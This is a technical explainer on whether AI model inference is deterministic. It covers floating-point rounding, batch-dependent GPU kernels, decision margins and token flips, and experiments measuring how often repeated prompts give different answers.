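# Whether trained AI models run deterministically on hardware, and where their consequences arise

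## What the claim says and how a trained model runs

A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a rule for using them to compute outputs from inputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Running the trained model on new input is called inference. In the large language models behind today's chatbots, inference turns a piece of text, called the prompt, into a continuation of that text. Computer chips carry out inference, and each step is simple arithmetic.

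A common claim about AI has two parts. The first is that running a trained model is a deterministic physical process, in which the same input leads through the same steps to the same output. The second is that consequences arise only once people embed the model in human or institutional systems, such as a bank or a government office. Someone who accepts both parts will tend to look for danger in how a model is used and to treat the computation itself as harmless.

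Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, states the first part of the claim: in theory, a trained network with fixed weights produces the same output for a given input. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, had already used this idea to argue against the suggestion that LaMDA, a conversational model from Google, was conscious. They wrote that the same prompts necessarily lead to the same outputs, and added in a footnote that any random selection would also repeat, given the same starting value. The version of *Deanthropomorphising NLP* published in PLOS ONE in 2024 calls language models "strictly deterministic automata", and applies the phrase even to their training. For inference, however, it claims only that the same prompts lead to the same probabilities for the next word, where the earlier version claimed the same outputs.

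It was already doubtful in 2022 that the claim extends to training. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) agree that a particular trained model gives one output per input, but deny that the procedure that produces the model does. To run code fast during training, the widely used programming library PyTorch selects how to execute it, and those selections can change the result. The claim here is only about running a model that already exists.

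The best-known statement close to the second part of the claim is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which may be worded exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious content is in the linked web page, which the model never receives, so nobody can tell whether the output is dangerous by inspecting the model alone. Other writers discuss AI in general. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) holds that impacts and risks emerge from interactions among algorithms, institutions, markets and users, and *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) discusses the criticism that a model's behaviour makes no sense apart from its institutional setting. None of these works quite says "only". Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and allow exceptions, and O'Keefe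 disputed even their version in a reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*.

### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a customer writes "refund order please" to an online shop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) follows this message through a toy language model small enough to check by hand.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This text has three. The model then carries out a forward pass, in which the tokens go through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, using the weights. An operation called attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it, so the result at "please" also reflects "refund" and "order". Some training methods deliberately add randomness to these layers, but the software normally switches that off for inference. The output at the last position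 is a list of numbers that represents the whole text so far. In the toy model the list has two entries, 1.0 and 0.5. In LaMDA, which had 137 billion weights, it had 8,192.

From this list the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does so by multiplying the list, entry by entry, with a second list that belongs to the candidate token, and adding up. For the candidate "look up order" the second list is 2.0 and 1.0, so the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

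$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model that makes the probabilities more or less even. With four candidates the toy model gives these values:

| Candidate next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
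| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Nothing random has happened up to this point. Chance, or the appearance of it, enters with the decoder, the software that picks one token. A sampling decoder gives each token a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, with the stretches laid end to end. It then gets a number in that range from a pseudo-random number generator and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 gives "look up order" and a draw of 0.7 gives "escalate case". At temperature 0.5, the stretch for "look up order" reaches 0.869, so the same draw of 0.7 would give that token instead.

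At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs skip the random draw and take the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding. The decision margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. When it is close to zero, a tiny disturbance in the logits can change which token is chosen. Here it is 1.15, far larger than such a disturbance.

The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. A different token early on therefore changes the input to every later step.

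Commercial services run models on graphics processors (GPUs), which are efficient when they handle many requests at once. The server therefore gathers prompts from different users into a batch and may regroup them while it is still generating the answers. The small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, may split up their additions differently for a batch of two than for a batch of two hundred. Computers round after each addition, so this can change the last digits of the logits, and the customer at the online shop can't know who else was in the batch.

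### What a seed settles

Sampling is consistent with the first part of the claim, even though it can make a chatbot give two different answers to the same question. The pseudo-random number generator used in sampling is a deterministic algorithm that produces the same stream of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed.

Hydari and Iqbal turn this into a short proof. They consider two copies of a model with the same weights, the same text so far and random number generators in the same state, and assume that equal texts give equal logits. Both copies then have equal probabilities and make the same draw, so they pick the same token. After both append it and their generators advance one step, the texts and generator states still match, so the argument applies to every later token. To demonstrate this, they supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small, old language model,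 twice on an ordinary processor and samples forty tokens from each copy with the same seed. The two outputs should match exactly.

So sampling alone does not settle whether inference is deterministic. If the logits repeat, a sampled run with a recorded seed repeats as well as a greedy one does. But neither a seed nor temperature 0 makes the logits repeat.

Providers' own documents support this. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs generated with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic" and warns that changes on the company's side can alter them. In a 2023 guide, OpenAI attributed the remaining differences to the "inherent non-determinism of our models", which leaves open whether the model or the server causes them. Microsoft, which also lets users set a seed, warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and server configuration identifier match.

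Some of these controls are also going away. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported that the company now lists the seed for chat requests as deprecated. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports a temperature setting, so users cannot ask for temperature 0.

### Five meanings of "deterministic"

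Much of the disagreement over the first part comes from people using one word for different properties. At least five are in play:

1. *Determinism on paper.* The model, as a mathematical function, assigns one set of logits to each input.
2. *Run-to-run determinism.* The same program gives the same bits each time it runs on the same inputs on the same machine.
3. *Batch invariance.* A request gives the same bits however many other requests the server processes with it.
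4. *Cross-hardware determinism.* The same model and input give the same bits on another type of chip.
5. *User-visible determinism.* A person who sends the same prompt again gets the same answer.

Determinism on paper is true almost by definition, and it is what Havlík means by "in theory". It holds even for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, because a computation on the input selects those sub-networks. The other four kinds of determinism depend on the particular machine or service, and one can hold where another fails.

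Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows this with two small tests. In one, a GPU multiplies the same two large matrices a thousand times, and every result is identical bit for bit. In the other, the GPU multiplies a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one row among 2,048. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the result for that row, but the two results differ, and by the same amount each time the script runs. The operation is therefore run-to-run deterministic but not batch-invariant. On another type of GPU, or with another version of PyTorch, the script may produce a different value and repeat it on every run, so cross-hardware determinism fails too.

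*BlockLock* (2026) reports the same pattern for whole language models. On each of three types of GPU, a request that ran alone gave the same tokens and the same top twenty logits in every repetition. When the request ran in an ordinary batch with a changing set of other requests, the results varied for some sets of prompts but not others.

Whether a language model on a busy server is deterministic depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the entire batch of requests, Thinking Machines can say that the server is deterministic, because the same batch always gives the same results. But a single user supplies only one prompt, and the rest of the batch varies with traffic, so the server is non-deterministic from the user's position. Both descriptions are correct, and in many arguments about determinism the two sides seem to be using different ones.

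User-visible determinism differs from the other kinds because it neither requires identical bits nor follows from them. Logits can differ in their last digits without changing the ranking of the tokens, and so the greedy answer stays the same. A provider can also run perfectly repeatable kernels but replace the model or change its instructions between runs, which can change the answer. Whether two answers count as the same also depends on how strict the standard is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes identical bits from two looser standards. One requires only that the spread of outputs over many runs stays stable, and the other only that the meaning stays stable, such as the option picked in a multiple-choice test. It cites experiments in which the final answers often varied much less than the wording around them.

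### Repeatable is not predictable

A system could pass all five tests and still be unpredictable, because each test compares one run with another. Predicting an output means knowing it before any run, and the only known general way to find a large model's output is to run the model.

A model cannot store every answer in advance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 9.5 × 10^93, continuations just twenty tokens long. Nobody can read the answer off the weights either. Havlík gives the example of a network that recognises cats. What it has learned about cats is spread over millions or billions of weights, and there is no list of rules that someone could check to predict whether it will classify the next picture as a cat. Havlík compares such networks to the weather, which may follow deterministic laws and yet respond to tiny differences in its starting conditions.

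People disagree about how deep this ignorance goes. Havlík regards the abilities of large networks as properties of the whole that do not reduce to the behaviour of single neurons. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an explanation in terms of the simple parts may well exist, but that people have yet to find it. On either view, knowing that a model is only deterministic arithmetic gives someone judging it now no grounds for confidence about what it will produce.

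Random processes can be predictable over many runs. In the refund example at temperature 1, nobody without the seed can predict a single run, but about 637 out of a thousand runs will begin with "look up order". Cooper and colleagues reserve the word "stochastic" for this kind of non-determinism, which probability theory can describe. Variation caused by server traffic may not be as predictable, because it has no fixed odds that anyone could look up.

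### Model, system, deployment, consequence

The second part of the claim depends on a few words that people often use loosely. The online shop example can illustrate all of them.

The *model* is the weights and the rule for computing with them. It takes in "refund order please" and outputs scores for tokens. It cannot access the order records or move money.

An *AI system* is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and interfaces through which it acts. In the support agent that Hydari and Iqbal describe, software combines the conversation, the refund policy and the list of available tools into one long text and passes it to the model. The software then treats the model's output as an instruction, carries it out, adds the result to the text and repeats the process. A few tokens can determine whether the agent looks up order A173 or escalates the dispute to a human, but only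 because the software acts on them.

Products named after a model are often systems in this sense. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions classifiers that screen requests about biology and cybersecurity, a default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and an option to send a declined request to a different model. Two customers of the same product may therefore get answers from different weights.

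*Deployment* means putting an AI system to use. The support agent is in *public deployment* when the shop's customers can write to it. If the company that developed the agent had let its own accounts department settle refunds with it before any outsider could use it, that would have been *internal deployment*, which serves the developer's own staff and machines.

A *consequence* is an effect on people, institutions or other systems outside the computation. The customer's money arriving or failing to arrive is a consequence. So is a mistaken payment by the accounts department during the internal trial, even though no member of the public had yet used the system. A logit of 2.5 and the token it leads to are not consequences.

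That last case shows how much the second part of the claim depends on the word "embed". If a trial inside the developer's own offices counts as embedding a model in an institution, the claim is fairly easy to defend and is consistent with harm long before release. If only public deployment counts, the claim is much stronger, and one clear case of harm before release would refute it.

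## Why the order of additions changes a model's output

Because of rounding, a GPU can give a different result for one row of numbers when it processes other rows alongside it. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round any result that needs more.

An example from Thinking Machines uses a number format that keeps only three significant digits. In this format, 1,230 + 23.4 = 1,253.4 is rounded to 1,250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1,273.4, which is rounded to 1,270. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum, 46.8, fits exactly, and 1,230 + 46.8 = 1,276.8 is rounded to 1,280. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

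### Rounding in BF16

Computers do the same in binary. A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, several for its scale and the rest for its digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles each time the scale doubles, so large numbers are further apart than small ones:

| Format | Bits for digits | Gap just above 1 | Gap between 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |
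| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number. BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, so it can hold numbers about as large as FP32 can, but with fewer significant digits than FP16.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give a sum whose result in BF16 depends on the order of addition: 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. If the computer adds from left to right, the first two numbers make about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. The nearest BF16 numbers are 1 and 1.0078125, and 1.0043 is slightly nearer the second, so it rounds up. If the computer adds 0.0027 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 then rounds down to 1 again.

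FP32 gives the same bits in both orders here, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits in FP32 too. The error can also be as large as the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the FP16 numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Added from left to right, they total 1. If the computer adds the last two first, the exact result is −65,503, which FP16 cannot hold, and the total comes to 0. Longer sums have more chances for the order to change the result. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

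### Why kernels add in different orders

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum of products. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of such a sum as a tree in which each branching point is an addition. A kernel could keep a single running total, which for 8,192 numbers takes 8,191 additions one after another. It could also add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the totals in pairs, and finish in 13 rounds. A large GPU has about a hundred cores or more working at once, so its kernels split up long chains of additions where they can.

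A kernel divides its work by cutting the output matrix into rectangular tiles and giving each tile to a core. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026; a different Cooper from the one who wrote about training code) lists tile size among the choices that can change the order of additions. Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the shape of the output tiles matters only indirectly. Each output number has its own running total whichever tile it belongs to, so cutting the output differently doesn't change the order. The order changes when a kernel splits the sum that produces an output number into parts.

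Small jobs can leave some of a chip's cores idle. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers is divided into 64 tiles of 128 by 128, enough to occupy 64 cores. The NVIDIA H100 that Cooper and colleagues used for some of their tests had 114 cores, so 50 would be idle. A *split-K* kernel uses these idle cores by dividing each sum into parts, computing the parts on different cores and adding the partial totals at the end.

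The best number of parts depends on the chip. For the same multiplication, a rule that sizes the split to fill the hardware gave 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100. When Cooper and colleagues split six multiplications into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, each multiplication produced five different results.

The best kernel also depends on the batch, because more requests mean more rows in the matrix. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library picks a kernel from the matrix dimensions by a method that NVIDIA does not publish, but Yang and colleagues found a way to detect where it splits a sum. They filled a row with zeros except for one tiny number and a pair that cancels, 1,024 and −1,024. Rounding erases the tiny number if 1,024 is added to a running total that already includes it, but not if the pair cancels in another part of the sum. By moving the pair along a sum of 576 products, they found that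 cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192.

The resulting changes look more like switches between a few ways of doing the same calculation than like random noise. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that batches of 16, 32 and 64 had exactly the same effect on a small Qwen model, presumably because the library used one order of addition for all three. With texts of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes tested had any effect. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the decision margin at about 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 changed none. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was batch-invariant.

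### Atomic additions and tensor cores

In every case so far, the order is fixed once the software has chosen a kernel, but with *atomic addition* it can vary between runs. Each core adds its partial total to a shared one as soon as that partial total is ready. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost but does not control which comes first. Cooper and colleagues ran a split-K kernel with atomic additions 50 times on the same inputs. In 15 of 18 combinations of matrix and chip, all 50 results differed. A version that added the parts in a fixed order gave the same result every time and was about 4% faster at the median.

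Chips also differ in how they add. Modern GPUs contain *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add several products in one step. They do not follow IEEE 754, the standard that specifies how ordinary processors round. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out their behaviour by feeding chips numbers chosen to expose each rounding step. They then wrote software imitations and corrected them until they matched the chips on millions of random inputs. For 16-bit inputs and FP32 totals they found three patterns among these data-centre chips:

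| Chips | Products added per rounding | Binary places kept while adding |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

Within each step, the chip lines up the products with the largest one and cuts off any digits beyond the last place it keeps. The result can also depend on which factors were multiplied. On a V100, adding two tiny numbers to 2.25 can give exactly 2.25 if the 2.25 is the product of 1 and 2.25, but slightly more if it is the product of 1.5 and 1.5.

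Cooper and colleagues saw a matching split between generations when they ran nine multiplications on tensor cores, using a 19-bit input format. The A100 and L40S agreed bit for bit on all nine, and the H100 differed from both every time. Although results differ between chips, each chip's arithmetic is repeatable. Badash and colleagues used an ordinary processor to reproduce, bit for bit, large multiplications from three generations of tensor cores.

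### Do threads finish in random order?

A popular explanation for why a model's answers change is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in a different order each time. Yuan and colleagues say that thread scheduling determines the order. If this were the usual cause, inference would not even be deterministic from run to run.

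He and Thinking Machines Lab object that a language model's forward pass normally uses no atomic additions, so thread timing cannot affect the order. Kernels can usually avoid atomic additions because a server tends to have many sums to compute at once, and each core can compute whole sums by itself. If a kernel has to split a sum of 100 numbers, it can add five groups of twenty in parallel and then combine the five totals in a fixed order. Only one common language-model operation is much slower without atomic additions, and it is part of training. On this account, changes in batch size are the main reason the order changes.

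The evidence mostly favours the objection. Before comparing batches, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice, and the repeat changed no token in any valid run. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user quotes a guarantee from an older cuBLAS manual that results will be bit-for-bit identical on every run for GPUs of the same design with the same number of cores, though not across versions of the library. Yuan and colleagues' own greedy-decoding experiments also fit the objection, because the twelve set-ups they compared differed in GPU type, number of GPUs or batch size, and each of these can change the order of additions without any race between threads.

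Still, the absence of atomic additions depends on the software. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that its matrix routines may give slightly different results from run to run on the same inputs, and describes modes that prevent this under certain conditions. NVIDIA offers three levels of determinism for parallel sums, and at the loosest level the total varies slightly from one call to the next. Run-to-run determinism is therefore a reasonable default assumption about language model inference, but anyone who relies on it has to check the kernels.

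### From a last digit to a different text

A flip is a change in the token that greedy decoding chooses. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a flip occurs exactly when another token's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the gap between them. If both logits rise by the same amount, the top token stays ahead of the other. In the paper's measurements, the size of the error inside the model did not distinguish the cases that diverged from those that didn't, but their decision margins differed about 150-fold.

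These margins are measured in *nats*, named after the natural logarithm. At temperature 1, a token that leads by $m$ nats is $e^m$ times as probable as the runner-up. In the refund example, "look up order" led by 1.15 nats, so it was about 3.2 times as probable as "escalate case". A lead of 0.1 nats would have made it only about 1.1 times as probable.

Yuan and colleagues show a case in BF16 where the model's most likely next word changed between two runs with different set-ups. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a lead of about 0.125 nats. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The margin had moved by roughly 0.125 nats, which is just two BF16 steps for logits between 8 and 16. The two answers then diverged because their inputs now contained different words.

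Rounding can leave two runs almost identical for hundreds of tokens, until a near-tie leads them to choose different tokens and their texts diverge. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared a request in a batch with a reference run whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch, and tracked the numbers that the model stores about each earlier position for use in attention. While both runs chose the same tokens, the difference between these numbers stayed small and flat. At the first differing token, it jumped to between 12 and 82 times its earlier level, depending on the model. The paper therefore did not find the gradual drift suggested by Yuan and colleagues, who write that small errors accumulate as the text grows.

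Chu and colleagues tested five models on three sets of maths and programming problems and found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps before the runs had diverged. In the four ordinary chat models, the token from the other run was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a model trained to reason at length, the other run's token was outside the top fifty in about 10% of flips, which a near-tie between two leading tokens cannot explain.

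### The odds that an answer diverges

Cooper and colleagues turned the comparison between margin and shift into a formula. They ran three models on A100, L40S and H100 chips and recorded the decision margin $g$ at 2.6 million positions. They also recorded the shift $\Delta$, the difference between the margins that two chips computed at the same position, up to the first token on which the chips disagreed. The chance $p$ of a flip at one token, and the chance that an answer of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere, are then:

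$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big] \qquad\qquad P(\text{divergence}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

The inner $P$ is the share of positions with a margin smaller than a given shift, and $\mathrm{E}$ averages this share over all shifts. The factor of one half is included because a shift is as likely to widen the margin as to narrow it. In the second formula, $(1-p)^L$ is the chance that none of the $L$ tokens flips. This calculation assumes that margins and shifts are independent and that every token has the same risk of flipping.

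Models are usually far from a tie, with median margins between 4 and 19 nats, but about 1% of positions have a margin below 0.1 nats. Under 0.1 nats, the share of positions below a given margin is proportional to that margin, at a rate of 0.06 to 0.17 per nat depending on the model. At a rate of 0.17, for example, 0.17% of positions have a margin below 0.01 nats.

The median shift between chips was 0.063 nats in BF16, about one step for a logit between 8 and 16. For a model with a rate of 0.06, the share of positions at risk is 0.06 × 0.063 = 0.0038, and half of that is $p$ = 0.0019. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of divergence is 1 − 0.9981^1000, or about 85%. When the models computed in FP32, with weights still stored in BF16, the median shift between the A100 and L40S was about 0.00002 nats. The same steps give:

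| Arithmetic | Median shift (nats) | Chance of a flip per token | Chance that 1,000 tokens diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.063 | 0.19% to 0.54% | 85% to 99.5% |
| FP32 | 0.00002 | 0.00006% to 0.00017% | 0.06% to 0.17% |

These figures are only illustrative, because they use the median shift where the formula uses the average over all shifts. A few large shifts can raise that average well above the median. Some BF16 shifts are also larger than 0.1 nats, where the simple proportion no longer holds.

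Cooper and colleagues used the full range in their calculation and compared the predicted divergence with what they measured. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chips in BF16, compared with between 0 and 0.51% in FP32. Across the 18 combinations of model, test and method in which any divergence occurred, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. This is good agreement for such a simple model, given that the rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%, though the median does not show how far off the worst predictions were. The per-token figures for BF16 are also close to the 0.3% to 1.3% that Chu and colleagues measured, even though their runs differed in batch size rather than chip type.

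### Why more precision does not end flips

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared all three formats on one small model, running texts alone and in a batch of 32. Out of 32,640 steps, 320 flipped in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical shift was eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected, because BF16 keeps three fewer binary digits. Flips were about seven times as common. In a separate FP16 run, all 62 flips came from the 4.3% of steps with a margin below 0.05.

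The test found no flips in FP32, but it was too small to rule them out. The typical shift in FP32 was about 870 times smaller than in FP16. If the number of flips falls in proportion, a test of this size should produce about 0.05 flips on average, so it would take a test twenty times larger to expect one.

Flips fall in proportion to the shifts because near-ties can be arbitrarily small. Cooper and colleagues found that roughly one position in 10,000 lies within 0.001 nats of a tie. An extra decimal digit of precision makes the shifts ten times smaller, which leaves a tenth as many positions at risk but never eliminates the risk. With the FP32 shift in the table, half of all answers would diverge within 400,000 to 1.2 million tokens. While testing ReproFuse, their own system for repeatable inference, Cooper and colleagues found one such position among 381,426 in a set of school maths problems.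 In FP32, an H100 computed an exact tie between two tokens that the A100 and L40S separated by 0.0000038 nats. The chips produced different tokens, but the final answer to the problem was the same.

*CertiSum* (2026) describes the one exception, *exact accumulation*, in which the running total is wide enough to hold every digit and the computer rounds only once, at the end. Every order gives the same bits, because an exact sum has only one correct rounding. According to Yang and colleagues, summing 64-bit numbers this way requires a running total 2,098 bits wide and several times the usual work.

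The alternative is to keep rounding but fix the order of additions, as batch-invariant kernels do. Some software already does this for certain operations, though its developers don't advertise it. On Apple's GPUs, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical bits whether a request ran alone or in a batch, at the same matrix shapes and precisions at which NVIDIA's software had produced flips. They concluded that, at least for this kind of operation, dependence on the batch is a software design choice, not a consequence of floating-point arithmetic itself.

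## Experiments that run the same prompt many times

Rounding differences matter to users only if they change the text the model returns. To see how often they do, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. With the temperature at 0 and each answer 1,000 tokens long, the model produced 80 different answers.

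All 1,000 answers opened with the same 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 arose because answers diverged later in the text. The most common version appeared only 78 times, so whichever answer a user got, another picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching it word for word.

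This is consistent with the lab's thousand identical matrix multiplications, because that test never changed the size of the matrices. On a server, the size changes with traffic, and the order of additions may change with it. When Thinking Machines switched to kernels that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model, prompt and temperature had not changed, so variation in batch size probably caused the 80 versions.

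Stored results can have a similar effect. Servers keep the values that attention has computed for earlier tokens, and they may process a long prompt in pieces. Suppose an attention kernel handles positions in blocks of 32, with 80 positions stored and 48 new. It needs five blocks if it processes the two groups separately, three for the stored positions and two for the new ones, but only four if it processes all 128 together. The two methods group the additions differently, so the last digits of the results can differ even though the text is the same.

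### Twelve set-ups for the same problems

Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied both the batch size and the hardware. They ran each problem in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They kept the prompts, weights and serving software the same and used greedy decoding. Two of their four models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The tests included two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

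In BF16, the standard deviations across the twelve set-ups were:

| Model | Accuracy, AIME (points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Length, AIME (tokens) | Length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
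| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

The length figures are averages over problems. They partly reflect the experiment's output limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

Both the preprint of this study and the conference version, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, report up to 9% variation in accuracy, and people often quote that figure. It is a standard deviation, and the gap between the best and worst scores was larger. For twelve scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart, which on this test means at least six problems.

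However, AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and thirty coin tosses would also give a standard deviation of about 9 points. On MATH500, the same model's scores varied by only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between set-ups. Most of these differences evidently didn't affect the score or cancelled out. In FP32, 2.2% of the answers differed.

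Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7, averaging the score over repeated runs. They conclude that rounding adds variation on top of the intended randomness, but these results are weaker. With 64 runs on each AIME problem, one reasoning model's average score varied more across set-ups in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). Random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points with that many runs, so the experiment can hardly show how much variation rounding added.

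### The same request with different neighbours

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the models' token probabilities. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times in batches with other questions. Each test kept the batch size fixed at 2, 4, 8 or 16 and changed only the other questions in the batch. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped at the first token where any run diverged.

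The probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four models and on all four chips, and model size made little difference in a further test with 270 million to 12 billion weights. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. The logits varied about equally everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes a probability $p$ by roughly

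$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A shift of 0.1 therefore changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but changes one of 0.99 by only about 0.001.

Small numerical differences can change sampled output even when the seed is fixed. If one token has a probability of 70% and the other 30%, a shift of 0.1 in the difference between their logits doesn't affect greedy decoding, whose choice can change only near a tie. Sampling picks a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and the same shift moves the boundary between the two tokens by 0.021, so about 2% of draws will pick a different token. Seeded sampling can therefore give a different result wherever two or more tokens have a real chance of being picked.

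Fu and colleagues found larger variations in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found larger variations in smaller batches. These findings may be compatible, because the two groups tested different changes at a fixed batch size. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch, and Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs.

It is less obvious why the neighbours matter when the batch size is fixed. Thinking Machines' account concerns the number of requests in a batch, not their contents. Fu and colleagues think that other work running on the GPU changes the order of operations. The lengths of the neighbouring questions and answers could also be responsible, because they change the shape of the computation and perhaps the choice of kernel. Rerunning an identical batch would help separate these explanations, but in this experiment the neighbours always changed.

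Cooper and colleagues provide a partial check by running greedy decoding on the same GPU in batches of 32, with three different seeds, which greedy decoding does not use. Depending on the model and the test, up to 25% of the paired answers differed, which they attribute to changes in which problems shared a batch. However, the 30 AIME problems all fit into one batch, so each problem should have shared its batch with the same others every time. Two of the three models repeated every AIME answer exactly, but the third, Llama-3.2-3B, differed in about 18% of pairs, which is hard to explain by batch composition.

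### Measurements on hosted services

Researchers who test a commercial service can't see the batch and usually can't see the hardware. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test that ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, are now old, but the results still show how much measured consistency depends on what counts as the same answer.

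GPT-4o answered a set of 100 college mathematics questions ten times. It chose the same option in all ten runs for 50% of the questions, but did not give identical text in all ten for any question. On an easier task about following directions, it chose the same option every time for 99.6% of the questions and gave identical text for 46%. Longer answers tended to agree less, as expected if each token has some chance of differing between runs.

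The accuracy of whole runs differed by up to 15 percentage points on some tasks. The paper's abstract also gives a gap of up to 70%, which is between two hypothetical scores. One counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the other only if all ten did. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%. The model's median score was 31.5%, and no actual run came close to either extreme.

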